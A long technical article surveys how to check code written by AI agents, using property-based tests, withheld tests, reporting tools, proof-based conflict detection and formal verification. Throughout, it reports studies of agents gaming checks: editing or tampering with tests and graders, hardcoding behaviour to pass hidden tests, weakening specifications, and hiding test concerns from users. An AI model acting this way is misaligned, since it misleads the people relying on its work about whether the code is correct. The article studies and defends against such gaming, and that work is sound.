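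Saving every counterexample and replaying it on each run stops an agent from getting faulty code through by rerunning the tests until they pass. Once a run catches the fault, the same code fails every later run, so the fault gets through only if the first run misses it. If a run uses 100 random inputs and misses the fault with probability 0.1, that is the fault's only chance. The agent could still add a special case for the saved input and try again, and the result would then depend on the new random inputs. Running more inputs makes this less likely to succeed. A run of 300 inputs misses the fault with probability 0.001, so ten tries let it through only about 1% of the time.

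By default, Hypothesis saves failing inputs in a folder inside the project, where an agent could delete them. No one seems to have measured how much replaying these inputs reduces gaming in practice.

### A separate author for the checks

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that the agent that writes the code should never see the checks that decide whether the code is released. A second agent, which has not seen the first one's conversation, writes tests from the specification. The system freezes those tests before the second agent reads the code and adds more tests. When a test fails, the first agent receives the input, the observed behaviour and the rule it broke, but not the test. The system then reruns all the frozen tests on the repaired code. For `split`, the agent would learn that one cent divided between two people paid out nothing.

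They tested this on three small services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service along with its own tests. The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected:

| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the code | Everything | 85.1% |
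| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, code afterwards | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, code afterwards | 85.1% |

The difference between the first and fourth rows comes from 12 of the 46 faults, of which eleven favoured the separate author and one favoured the original agent. One requirement was that the payment service recognise a repeated request from the same user, even if the user had logged in again. The original agent implemented this correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not have failed if a later change broke it.

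All the services the agent wrote were correct, so the study shows that agents' tests of their own code have gaps, but not that a separate test writer prevents cheating. It also doesn't support using another company's model to write the tests, although GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at writing them. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs after a library changes, likewise suggests that the test writer's ability matters more than its independence. Wrong repairs passed the tests at a rate of 0.161 per attempt when one model wrote both the repair and the tests, and 0.187 when different models wrote them. But models that misread a release note tended to write tests that agreed with the misreading. The evidence therefore favours choosing the best available test writer, giving it a fresh context and withholding the code at first.

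Tests written by separate authors can also reject correct code. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the tests written in fresh contexts contradicted the correct implementation. Even these low rates matter because a single wrong test can block a release. The specification-first tests from Sonnet 5.5 would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even after Sion and April allowed for a bug in their own test runner. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), test suites that four models wrote from specifications alone accepted the correct human-written implementation only 30% to 56% of the time. Low error rates per test can produce figures like these. If each test has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a suite of 30 tests accepts a correct program only about 55% of the time.

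The agent therefore needs a way to dispute a failure. Sion and April let the agent reject any counterexample that contradicted the specification. One of these objections revealed the bug in their test runner, which had been calling some tests without the arguments they needed.

### Keeping the checks out of reach

The simplest protection is to ignore the agent's changes to the tests. In the grading system described in *FrogNano* (2026), the program that runs the tests restores the intended versions of the graded test files before the final run, so any edits the agent made to them have no effect on the result.

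*The Verification Horizon* gives some evidence that such protection works. Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed a model's behaviour in training environments from which they had already removed several known shortcuts. The model passed 60% of its attempts overall, but only 47% of those in which it tampered with tests and 41% of those in which it tampered with the grading program. Tampering wasn't a reliable way to pass, but these figures don't show its effect on an individual attempt, because the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it was already failing. When the model retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72% of the time.

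For a property-based test, the protected files should include everything that affects the result: the generator, helper functions, Hypothesis settings, saved counterexamples and the test runner's configuration. The agent can add its own tests in a separate folder.

Making the test files read-only does not protect the assertions if the agent's code runs in the same process. In Python, the agent's `split` function could replace the built-in `sum`, and the next line of the test would then use the replacement. A safer design runs `split` in a separate process that receives two numbers and returns plain text. The checking program converts the text to whole numbers and applies the properties, so neither an altered `sum` nor objects rigged to pass the checks can reach it. The agent's workspace needs limits too, since models' scores fell sharply when Cursor restricted internet access and removed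 the project history that contained the fixes.

A team can also withhold some checks from the agent, but hiding their source code is not enough. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a web table as a reusable library in a different programming framework. In 12 runs, the agents could use 222 hidden tests but could see only each test's name and whether it passed. The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

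In 11 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the agents passed at least 221 tests; in the other, the agent never ran them. But in five of six GPT-5.5 runs and two of six Claude Opus 4.7 runs, parts of the library were missing or unused because the agent had put the behaviour directly into the page. Disabling the unused library functions did not change the scores. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries but passed only 148 to 189 tests. The agents used the feedback to get the behaviour right, but they also learned from it which parts of the request nobody was checking.

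At least one held-out check should therefore run only at the end, give the agent no feedback, and cover something the visible tests do not. For example, if the agent can see a property-based test of `split`, the held-out check might test the balances in the flatmates' app. This check would fail if the agent wrote a correct `split` but left the app using the old one.

### Reviewing and attacking the checks

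It makes sense to review changes to checks first, because a weakened check affects every later change that relies on it, and a change to a test is usually much shorter than the code that comes with it. Whether this order helps reviewers appears to be untested. A reviewer would easily spot a deleted assertion about a sum, but would be less likely to notice a generator that produces only multiples of `n`.

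Running the changed test is more reliable than reading it. The team can keep a correct and a faulty version of `split`, and require every new version of the test to accept the correct one and reject the faulty one. The test with the altered generator would fail this requirement.

Rajan applied the same rule to tests that a model had written to block known wrong patches. Of these tests, 61.9% failed on the correct fix. A language model also judged which tests would block the wrong patches. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong.

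Automatic checks can catch cruder problems, such as new test files that contain no assertions. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) suggests flagging these files automatically. It found that the share of new test files with strong oracles ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the coding agent.

A team can also try to fool its checks before relying on them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers to test the programs that grade models during training. A deliberately careless code checker accepted about 56% of the wrong programs. In a step-by-step repair, the rate fell from 55% to 26% once the checker stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero once it also ran hidden tests. These were toy checkers, and Ray designed the strict version with the same kinds of wrong answer in mind, so the zero is little evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar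 ones.

Rajan had models attack the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by trying to write patches that passed without solving the issue. The models saw the tests and the beginning of each correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. A passing patch counted as a success if it behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input, even if the difference was harmless. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected an input described in the issue on 21.8% of tasks. A team should repeat such attacks when it adopts a stronger model, because the new model may be able to defeat checks that the old one could not.

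### Letting the agent report a broken task

Strict protection leaves an agent with no honest way to finish if the test itself is wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, an August study, examined whether a reporting tool would help. Eight models attempted the nine EvilGenie problems with bad tests, five times each under every condition. Some had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both:

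| What the agent had | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

The combination did not noticeably change how many problems the agents solved. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect. Agents often recognised defects without mentioning them to the user. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of attempts, but in their submitted answers in only 12%.

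With both the tool and the policy in place, 19 attempts still involved cheating. In 15 of them, the agent edited test files, which making those files read-only would have prevented. All 19 came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither.

The prompt also told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the tool's effect is hard to separate from the effect of that advice. Gomez selected models that already cheated fairly often, and nine contest problems are a narrow basis for predicting behaviour on other work. The study also counted any edit to a test file as cheating, including 70 attempts in which the submitted solution was correct. Even so, a reporting tool takes little work to add, and the team can use an accurate report to find the test that needs repair.

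### Proving a conflict before work starts

A team can also look for a contradiction before giving the task to an agent. SpecGuard, which Biyani and Dvijotham presented in October 2026, does this with three agents and Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs:

1. The first agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean.
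2. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging or correcting them.
3. The third connects the two, so that Lean can run the specification on each test's input and compare the result with the expected answer.

If the specification fails a test, then no program f can satisfy both:

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

In one task, Django had to print years with four digits. The researchers changed a test to expect "001" for the year 1. The Lean specification produced "0001", and Lean confirmed the mismatch by computing both sides.

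Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and measured false positives on the original versions. For comparison, they also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each task directly, by majority vote over five answers:

| Method and model | Conflicts detected | Conflicts proved | Wrongly cleared | Undecided | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
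| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

The highest detection rate, 72.8%, and the highest proof rate, 51.1%, come from different models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, direct judgement detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms, but it cleared nearly 40% of the broken tasks. When SpecGuard failed, it often left the task undecided instead. Holding back undecided tasks as well as those flagged as conflicting would stop about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

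Lean checks only that the two translations conflict, so the proof is only as reliable as the translations. A manual audit of 60 correct verdicts with proofs found 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one proof about the plotting library Matplotlib, the connection between the specification and the test always reported a failure, regardless of what the test expected. The verdict happened to be right, but the proof gave no evidence for it.

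SpecGuard found nine of the 22 real conflicts from public projects and proved eight of those nine. It wrongly cleared one conflict and left the other twelve undecided. It also relies on the task description being trustworthy, so it offers no protection if someone tampers with the description.

A specification that computes a single answer can also create a false conflict. If a Lean version of `split` returned `[4, 3, 3]` for 10 cents and three people, it would contradict a test expecting `[3, 3, 4]`, although the request allows both. Checking the test's expected answer against the properties avoids this. `check_split(10, 3, [3, 3, 4])` passes, while `check_split(100, 4, [25, 25, 25, 26])` fails because the shares add up to 101. Biyani and Dvijotham list property-based testing as a possible source of weaker evidence about conflicts than proof, but they did not evaluate it.

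### Why no single reward is enough

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check can keep guiding a coding model as it improves. People rarely write down everything they want, so a check covers only part of it. Training rewards whatever passes, which encourages the model to find ways to pass without doing the task. The Qwen Team wants a reward to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard for the model to exploit. They argue that existing methods usually meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests don't fully capture what people want, expert review is hard to scale, and language model judges are scalable and more faithful than tests but easier to exploit.

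The team saw one such exploit when training models to build web pages. Judges that looked at the code and screenshots led the models to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the running page did not have this effect.

In another experiment, the team monitored a model's actions during training and penalised known shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed with a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the same monitor was also used to classify the passes, so any shortcut it missed would inflate the second figure. The team tried to limit this by having another agent search for new shortcuts and adding them to the monitor.

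The argument is strongest for open-ended work. For a function as small as `split`, the properties can cover the whole request, so a model whose code satisfies them on every input has done the task. For a web page or a large application, property-based tests take little effort and are hard to memorise, but they capture the request only as well as the listed properties do.

No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent with property-based tests as its reward. The closest is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which used logic puzzles. A model saw descriptions of trains and had to find a rule for which ones travelled east, such as "trains with a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that looked only at the given examples. The researchers built a second checker that renamed the trains before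 applying the model's answer. This check relies on a metamorphic relation, since renaming the trains doesn't affect a real rule but breaks a list of names.

They then trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. The copy trained on the examples alone increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the other copy almost never did. This suggests that rewarding a property can prevent a shortcut that rewarding examples encourages, at least when the property targets that shortcut. A coding agent has many more shortcuts available. Weak tests may not always do much damage in training, though. Rajan cites an experiment on short programming exercises in which training with tests that accepted some wrong programs changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

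## Proving agent-written code correct

Fresh inputs stop an agent from preparing its answers in advance, but a test still checks only a sample of the possible inputs. A verifier accepts code only if a proof covers every input the precondition allows.

### How a verifier works

Here is `split` in a form close to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Split(total: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
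  requires total >= 0 && n >= 1
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall a, b :: 0 <= a < n && 0 <= b < n
            ==> shares[a] - shares[b] <= 1
{
  var q, r := total / n, total % n;
  shares := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && |shares| == i
    invariant Sum(shares) == i * q + Min(i, r)
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i
                ==> q <= shares[k] <= q + 1
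  {
    shares := shares + [if i < r then q + 1 else q];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the precondition, and the `ensures` lines state the three properties of `split` as postconditions. As before, `q` is the quotient and `r` the remainder. The loop adds one share at a time and charges the extra cents to the first `r` people. The full file would define the short helper functions `Sum` and `Min`.

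The lines marked `invariant` are loop invariants, which must hold before the loop starts and again after every pass. The verifier needs them because it doesn't run the loop. The number of passes depends on `n`, and the proof has to cover every `n` at once. The verifier therefore checks one pass in general, using only the facts in the invariants. For the invariant about the sum, this produces three proof obligations:

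1. The invariant holds on entry. At that point `i` is 0 and the list is empty, so the sum is 0. The invariant requires 0 × q + min(0, r), which is also 0.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose the sum is iq + min(i, r) before a pass. If i is less than r, the loop adds q + 1, and the sum goes from iq + i to (i + 1)q + (i + 1). Otherwise the loop adds q, and the sum goes from iq + r to (i + 1)q + r. Both results are what the invariant requires for i + 1.
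3. On exit, the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop stops once i is at least n, and the first invariant keeps i from exceeding n, so i = n. The sum is then nq + min(n, r). Since a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, this equals nq + r, which is the total.

The verifier checks the other invariants the same way. It also checks that the loop ends, which it must because n − i falls by one on every pass and can't go below zero.

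In the agent's original version, every share is q. If a bill leaves a remainder, the first pass adds q to the sum where the invariant requires q + 1, so the proof fails. The agent could change the invariant to `Sum(shares) == i * q`, which the faulty loop preserves, but the sum on exit would then be nq, which is less than the total. As long as the postconditions stay the same, no invariant will make the verifier accept the faulty loop.

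Correct code can also fail verification. Without the last invariant, `Split` would return the same shares, but the verifier would have no facts about individual shares when the loop ends, so it couldn't prove that they differ by at most one cent. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a C function that finds the first position of a value in an array. One version lacked the invariant that no earlier element matches, and the verifier proved only 21 of its 22 obligations. A failed proof can therefore mean that the code is wrong or just that an invariant is missing, whereas a failed property-based test provides an input to try.

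### Solvers and kernels

Dafny sends its proof obligations to a solver, a program that searches for values that would violate a formula. If the solver proves that none exist, the obligation holds. Verus does the same for programs written in Rust. The program's author supplies the invariants and an occasional hint, such as that adding a share to the list raises `Sum` by that amount.

In Lean, the author writes the proof, usually with commands that each produce several steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects any that are invalid, whether a person or an agent wrote the proof.

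Solvers save work, but when a solver times out on a proof obligation, the author can do little about it. In Lean, the author can always break a difficult step into smaller ones.

With either kind of tool, the structure of the code affects how hard it is to prove correct. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two functions that find the largest number in a list. The recursive function compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof can follow the same pattern. The shorter function goes through the list and updates a running maximum, but its proof needs a more general statement that covers every possible starting value. The paper's agent plans the code and the proof together before writing either, which raised its success rate by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler approaches.

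### How often models succeed

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) provides the usual baseline. "Vericoding" means generating code and a proof from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications. In September 2025, language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The models had five attempts for most tasks, and they saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

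The Lean figure is now well out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) ran GPT-5.4 as an agent on 423 of the Lean tasks. The agent solved 95.0% of them, with up to 50 model calls per task and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library.

The 2025 figures also don't show how much harder Lean is than Dafny. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that the benchmark sometimes has different problems in different languages, or specifications of different difficulty for the same problem. If the Dafny version of `split` required only that there be `n` shares, while the Lean version required all three properties, a success in Dafny would mean much less than one in Lean.

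AlgoVeri removes this difference. It has 77 textbook algorithms, such as insertion into a balanced tree, with the same preconditions and postconditions in all three languages. A language model also checks that each verified solution uses the requested algorithm:

| Model | Rounds of repair | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
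| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

Dafny was still the easiest, although models succeeded there only about half as often as in the vericoding benchmark. In Dafny the models mostly got stuck on errors in their logic, in Verus they often failed to produce valid syntax, and in Lean they sometimes relied on lemmas that don't exist. Even this comparison slightly disadvantages Lean, because matching the specifications across languages meant writing some of them in a way that is unnatural in Lean.

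Results are comparable only if the budgets match as well as the tasks. In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.1% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean with their planning method and 39.0% as an ordinary agent. Each run could use Lean's tools and was limited to three hours and $30.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust with Verus, also shows the effect of repeated attempts. In a single attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a problem's description 97.5% of the time and a correct specification 57.2% of the time. Given correct code and a correct specification, it completed the proof 13.8% of the time. It produced all three from the description alone 6.8% of the time. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate for proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. With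 ten independent attempts and no error messages, it reached only 20.5%.

Scores have risen sharply on two older Lean benchmarks, Verina and CLEVER. According to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026), the best general-purpose model in Verina's original evaluation proved 3.6% of its 189 statements, and the best specialised provers about 11%. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, December 2025) reports that the Aristotle system settled 183 of the statements, proving 160 and disproving 23 with counterexamples, so about one in eight of the benchmark's statements was false. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports a score of 100%, which the Verina team confirmed.

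Those scores are for proofs about code that the benchmark supplies. When agents also had to write the code and follow instructions about the algorithm, the best result in the study by Li and colleagues was 77.2%.

CLEVER also requires the model to write a formal specification from a description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. The model then writes the code and proves the code correct. The best original score was 1 out of 161 tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, raised this to 59 with current agents and found that much of the remaining gap came from the benchmark. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and the CLEVER team agreed. On tasks with sound references, agents produced a defensible specification and verified code up to 96.2% of the time.

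Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable interpretation. For `split`, one specification might let anyone pay the extra cent and another might require the first person to pay it. Both fit the request, but they aren't equivalent, so CLEVER's method would reject whichever differed from the reference.

Agents still fail some harder Lean tasks. On the *AutoSpec* benchmark (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0% of 159 tasks, with up to 100 tool calls for each. Problems about graphs and matrices were among the hardest.

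### From functions to repositories

Agents are now good at isolated proofs, even ones from real projects. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a set of such proofs, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). Proving a whole repository correct is harder because a proof about one function may depend on facts about many others.

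For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 repositories into Lean and gave agents 90 minutes on each to write the missing functions and prove every specification. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. The unfinished proofs often depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 repositories and was often still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have helped.

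*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Their proofs run to 1.6 million lines. Nobody has to read most of those lines, as long as the proof checker accepts the proofs and they establish the intended theorem.

### Linking a proof to the code that ships

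A proof about the Dafny `Split` doesn't cover the Python `split` that the flatmates' app runs. A team could write the app in the verifier's language from the start, but most existing projects can't easily do that. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead verifies a model of the code being changed, and does this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

One task concerns a histogram in the plotting library Matplotlib. Part of the plot was cut off because the library calculated its bounds from a simplified set of points. Agents built the verified version in three steps:

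1. They wrote a formal specification. The bounding box must contain every point, and each of its four sides must touch at least one point.
2. They summarised the existing function that supplies the points with an axiom, a statement that the proof assumes. The axiom is that in a certain mode the function returns every point in order.
3. They rewrote the developers' fix in the verifier's language and proved that it meets the specification. The code from before the fix had to fail the same check.

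This proves the model correct, but not yet Matplotlib. To link the two, the researchers tested the axioms on the real functions with generated inputs and rejected any axiom that failed even once. They also ran an executable version of the model and the repaired Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs and compared the results. One of their three verifiers, Nagini, works on Python directly. For the other two, an agent had to translate the model into Python first, a step the researchers call "the weakest link in the guarantee". Finally, an LLM compared the model with the patch line by line. The connection between the proof and the program therefore depends on a form of property-based testing.

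The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same tasks with different kinds of help:

| What the agent had besides the issue | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

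Requiring the agent to write and verify a specification didn't help, mainly because its specifications often covered only part of the required behaviour. A correct specification helped a lot, and the English version helped the most by this measure.

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. When they also required a proof, and a match between the proved model and the patch, the formal results fell by only 0.9 points on average. The English result fell by 17.8 points when an auditor searched for tests that the developers' fix passed and the agent's patch failed. But the auditor could use any difference from the developers' fix, while the verifier checked only what the specification covered. Running the same audit on both groups would have made the comparison fairer.

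That audit also lowered the unaided agent's success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%, rejecting nearly a third of the patches that had passed. New tests, rather than proofs, exposed these faults. Some of the differences may be harmless, as in the earlier comparisons of patches.

The procedure also starts from a known correct fix, which a team reviewing new code doesn't have. And some changes have no behaviour to specify. On the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the method worked for 242 of 266 Python tasks, and most of the failures were on changes that only renamed or moved code.

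### What a proof costs

Before agents, the main burden of proving code correct was the expert time it took. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) cites four expert person-years for verifying the engine that decides who may access what in Amazon's cloud. The paper's own example, a C function that adds an item to the end of a list, needs 34 lines of annotations for 16 lines of code.

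In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. Agents can write most of these lines, but someone still has to read the specification. Reading it instead of the code would save little. Reading both would take longer than ordinary review, and *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) calls verification done that way "a net tax on engineering velocity". The saving is greater when a short specification covers a long program, such as an optimised sorting function that only has to return its input in order.

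Verifiers also restrict the code that agents can write. VeriContest leaves out problems that need floating-point arithmetic or data structures such as priority queues, because Verus supports only part of Rust. Wang, Sun and colleagues had models writing C avoid complicated pointers and loops with multiple exits, and keep any value the proof needs in a named variable. Together with a repair procedure, these rules raised the share of verified solutions that matched the request from 5.5% to 44.5% on one benchmark and from 6.5% to 58.7% on another.

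An agent may also choose slow code because it is easier to prove correct. In five of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined, the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The results were correct, but a proof of correctness doesn't usually cover speed. A team needs to measure speed separately.

### When to use a proof and when to use a test

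A property-based test is usually a better choice than a proof while the requirements are still changing, because a small change to a postcondition can invalidate a long proof. It also suits code that depends on systems the verifier cannot check, such as a payment service or a web browser. It runs the code that will ship and usually finds ordinary mistakes sooner.

A proof is worth more when the specification is short and stable and a rare failure would be serious. A test can pass on 30,000 random inputs even if a fault affects one input in 10,000. That may be acceptable for the flatmates' app, but it isn't for code that controls access to other people's data, because an attacker won't choose inputs at random.

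Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for using proof much more widely in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, partly because an agent can learn to satisfy any fixed set of tests. De Moura accepts that testing is useful and often finds bugs with little effort, but it doesn't give the guarantee that a proof does. Proofs used to take too much work, and agents are removing that obstacle. In one experiment, an agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. De Moura wants to rebuild the most widely used software in this way, starting with cryptography and core libraries. Verified components would also be easier to combine, because each would be proved to meet a shared specification.

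De Moura also prefers Lean's approach over automatic solvers, because a solver that returns only pass or fail gives an agent nothing to learn from, and a proof may stop working when the solver changes. The benchmark results support only part of this. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of repair, and GPT-5.5 more than tripled its rate in Verus over ten, so agents can learn from the errors these tools report. Given identical specifications, models also did better in Dafny than in Lean. More recent Lean results suggest that better models and tools have narrowed the gap, but nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with current agents.

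The essay's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is too strong. An agent can't get past a sound proof checker by memorising inputs, but it can weaken the specification or use a command that makes the verifier assume something without proof. Zhao and colleagues found models using such commands in AlgoVeri. A team therefore has to protect a specification from the agent just as it would protect a test.

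The larger objection is that someone has to write the specification. De Moura expects this to be easier than writing optimised code, but on VeriContest 57.2% of GPT-5.5's specifications were correct, compared with 97.5% of its programs. De Moura acknowledges that specifications can be difficult and suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For `split`, this could be `deal`, the function that hands out one cent at a time. An agent would then prove that the two functions give the same shares for every bill, apart from their order. Someone would still have to check `deal`, but it is short enough to read.

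## What a passing proof leaves unchecked

If the specification of `split` leaves out the rule about evenness, a verifier can prove this function correct:

```python
def split(total, n):
    return [total] + [0] * (n - 1)
```

The proof is valid even though one person pays for everybody. A proof is also a poor reason to accept code if the agent changed the specification or told the verifier to assume the hard part without proving it. Even when the agent has done neither, the proof's guarantee depends on the software that checks the proof and runs the program.

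### How much a specification allows

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of example into a test. It calls a specification weak if two programs that both verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input. A strong specification allows exactly one output for each valid input. For 10 cents and three people, the incomplete specification of `split` allows `[4, 3, 3]`, `[10, 0, 0]` and even `[30, -10, -10]`.

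Their tool first tries to prove that a specification is strong. It writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the method's preconditions and postconditions for this proof, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if those conditions allow only one output for each input. If the proof fails, the tool makes mutants of the method and keeps those that still verify against the specification. It then runs them and the original on inputs from Hypothesis until two outputs differ.

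One method in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0. The tool replaced the whole method with `result := 0`, which verified. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and found that 85% had weak specifications. In one benchmark, a language model had written some of the specifications, which were meant to be strong. Of the 359 such specifications in single-method files, 252 were weak. In the other, human annotators had judged about 185 specifications strong, but 19 of those were weak.

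The tool settled 91% of the methods by itself. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 settled almost all the rest for about $90. Nobody had to trust the agent, because Dafny and a separate validator checked each proof or pair of programs it produced.

Verified systems have had gaps similar to those in benchmark exercises. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet ignored duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers disabled the feature with a small patch, the system still verified. In the flatmates' app, the same fault could record a bill twice if someone's phone resent it.

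### Freedom that does no harm

By this definition, even the full specification of `split` is weak, because it allows both `[4, 3, 3]` and `[3, 3, 4]` when three people split 10 cents. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a weak specification is necessarily incomplete only when the task has a single right answer.

A reviewer therefore has to decide whether both outputs are acceptable. This is probably easier than finding the gap by reading formulas, since it's easy to see that `[10, 0, 0]` isn't an even split. If the outputs may differ only in the order of the shares, the team could instead ask for a proof of a weaker claim, that any two allowed outputs are equal after sorting. The three properties together guarantee this, but the two without evenness don't.

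A strong specification can still be wrong. A rule that the first person pays everything allows exactly one output for every bill. The precondition can also be too narrow. Suppose someone adds this line to the full specification:

```dafny
requires total % n == 0
```

Only equal shares now satisfy the three properties, so the specification counts as strong. The agent's original `split` loses the remainder, but it also verifies against this specification because the proof no longer covers bills that have one. A reviewer should read the preconditions as carefully as the postconditions.

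### How often agents get the specification right

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a precondition and postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Verus specifications are logical formulas that don't normally run as code, so the researchers extended Verus to turn them into executable checks. They then ran these checks on hidden inputs and outputs, some correct and some not. The hidden cases included inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

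The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every hidden case on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Newer models may do better, but scores fell as the researchers added test cases, so some of the specifications that passed may still contain mistakes. Agents often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

The researchers illustrate the possible mistakes with the simple task of finding where a number first appears in a sorted list, or returning −1 if it isn't there.

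| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | Code that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | Code that returns the last position can pass |
| The precondition allows unsorted lists | A correct program that relies on sorting fails |
| The postcondition never allows −1 | A correct program fails when the number is missing |

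A wrong program that passes verification is harder to notice than a correct program that fails, because only a failure gives someone a reason to investigate.

A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the faulty ones that the tests caught. So, like a test oracle, a specification is worth trying on a few right and wrong answers before anyone starts a proof.

### Training on contracts that ask for too little

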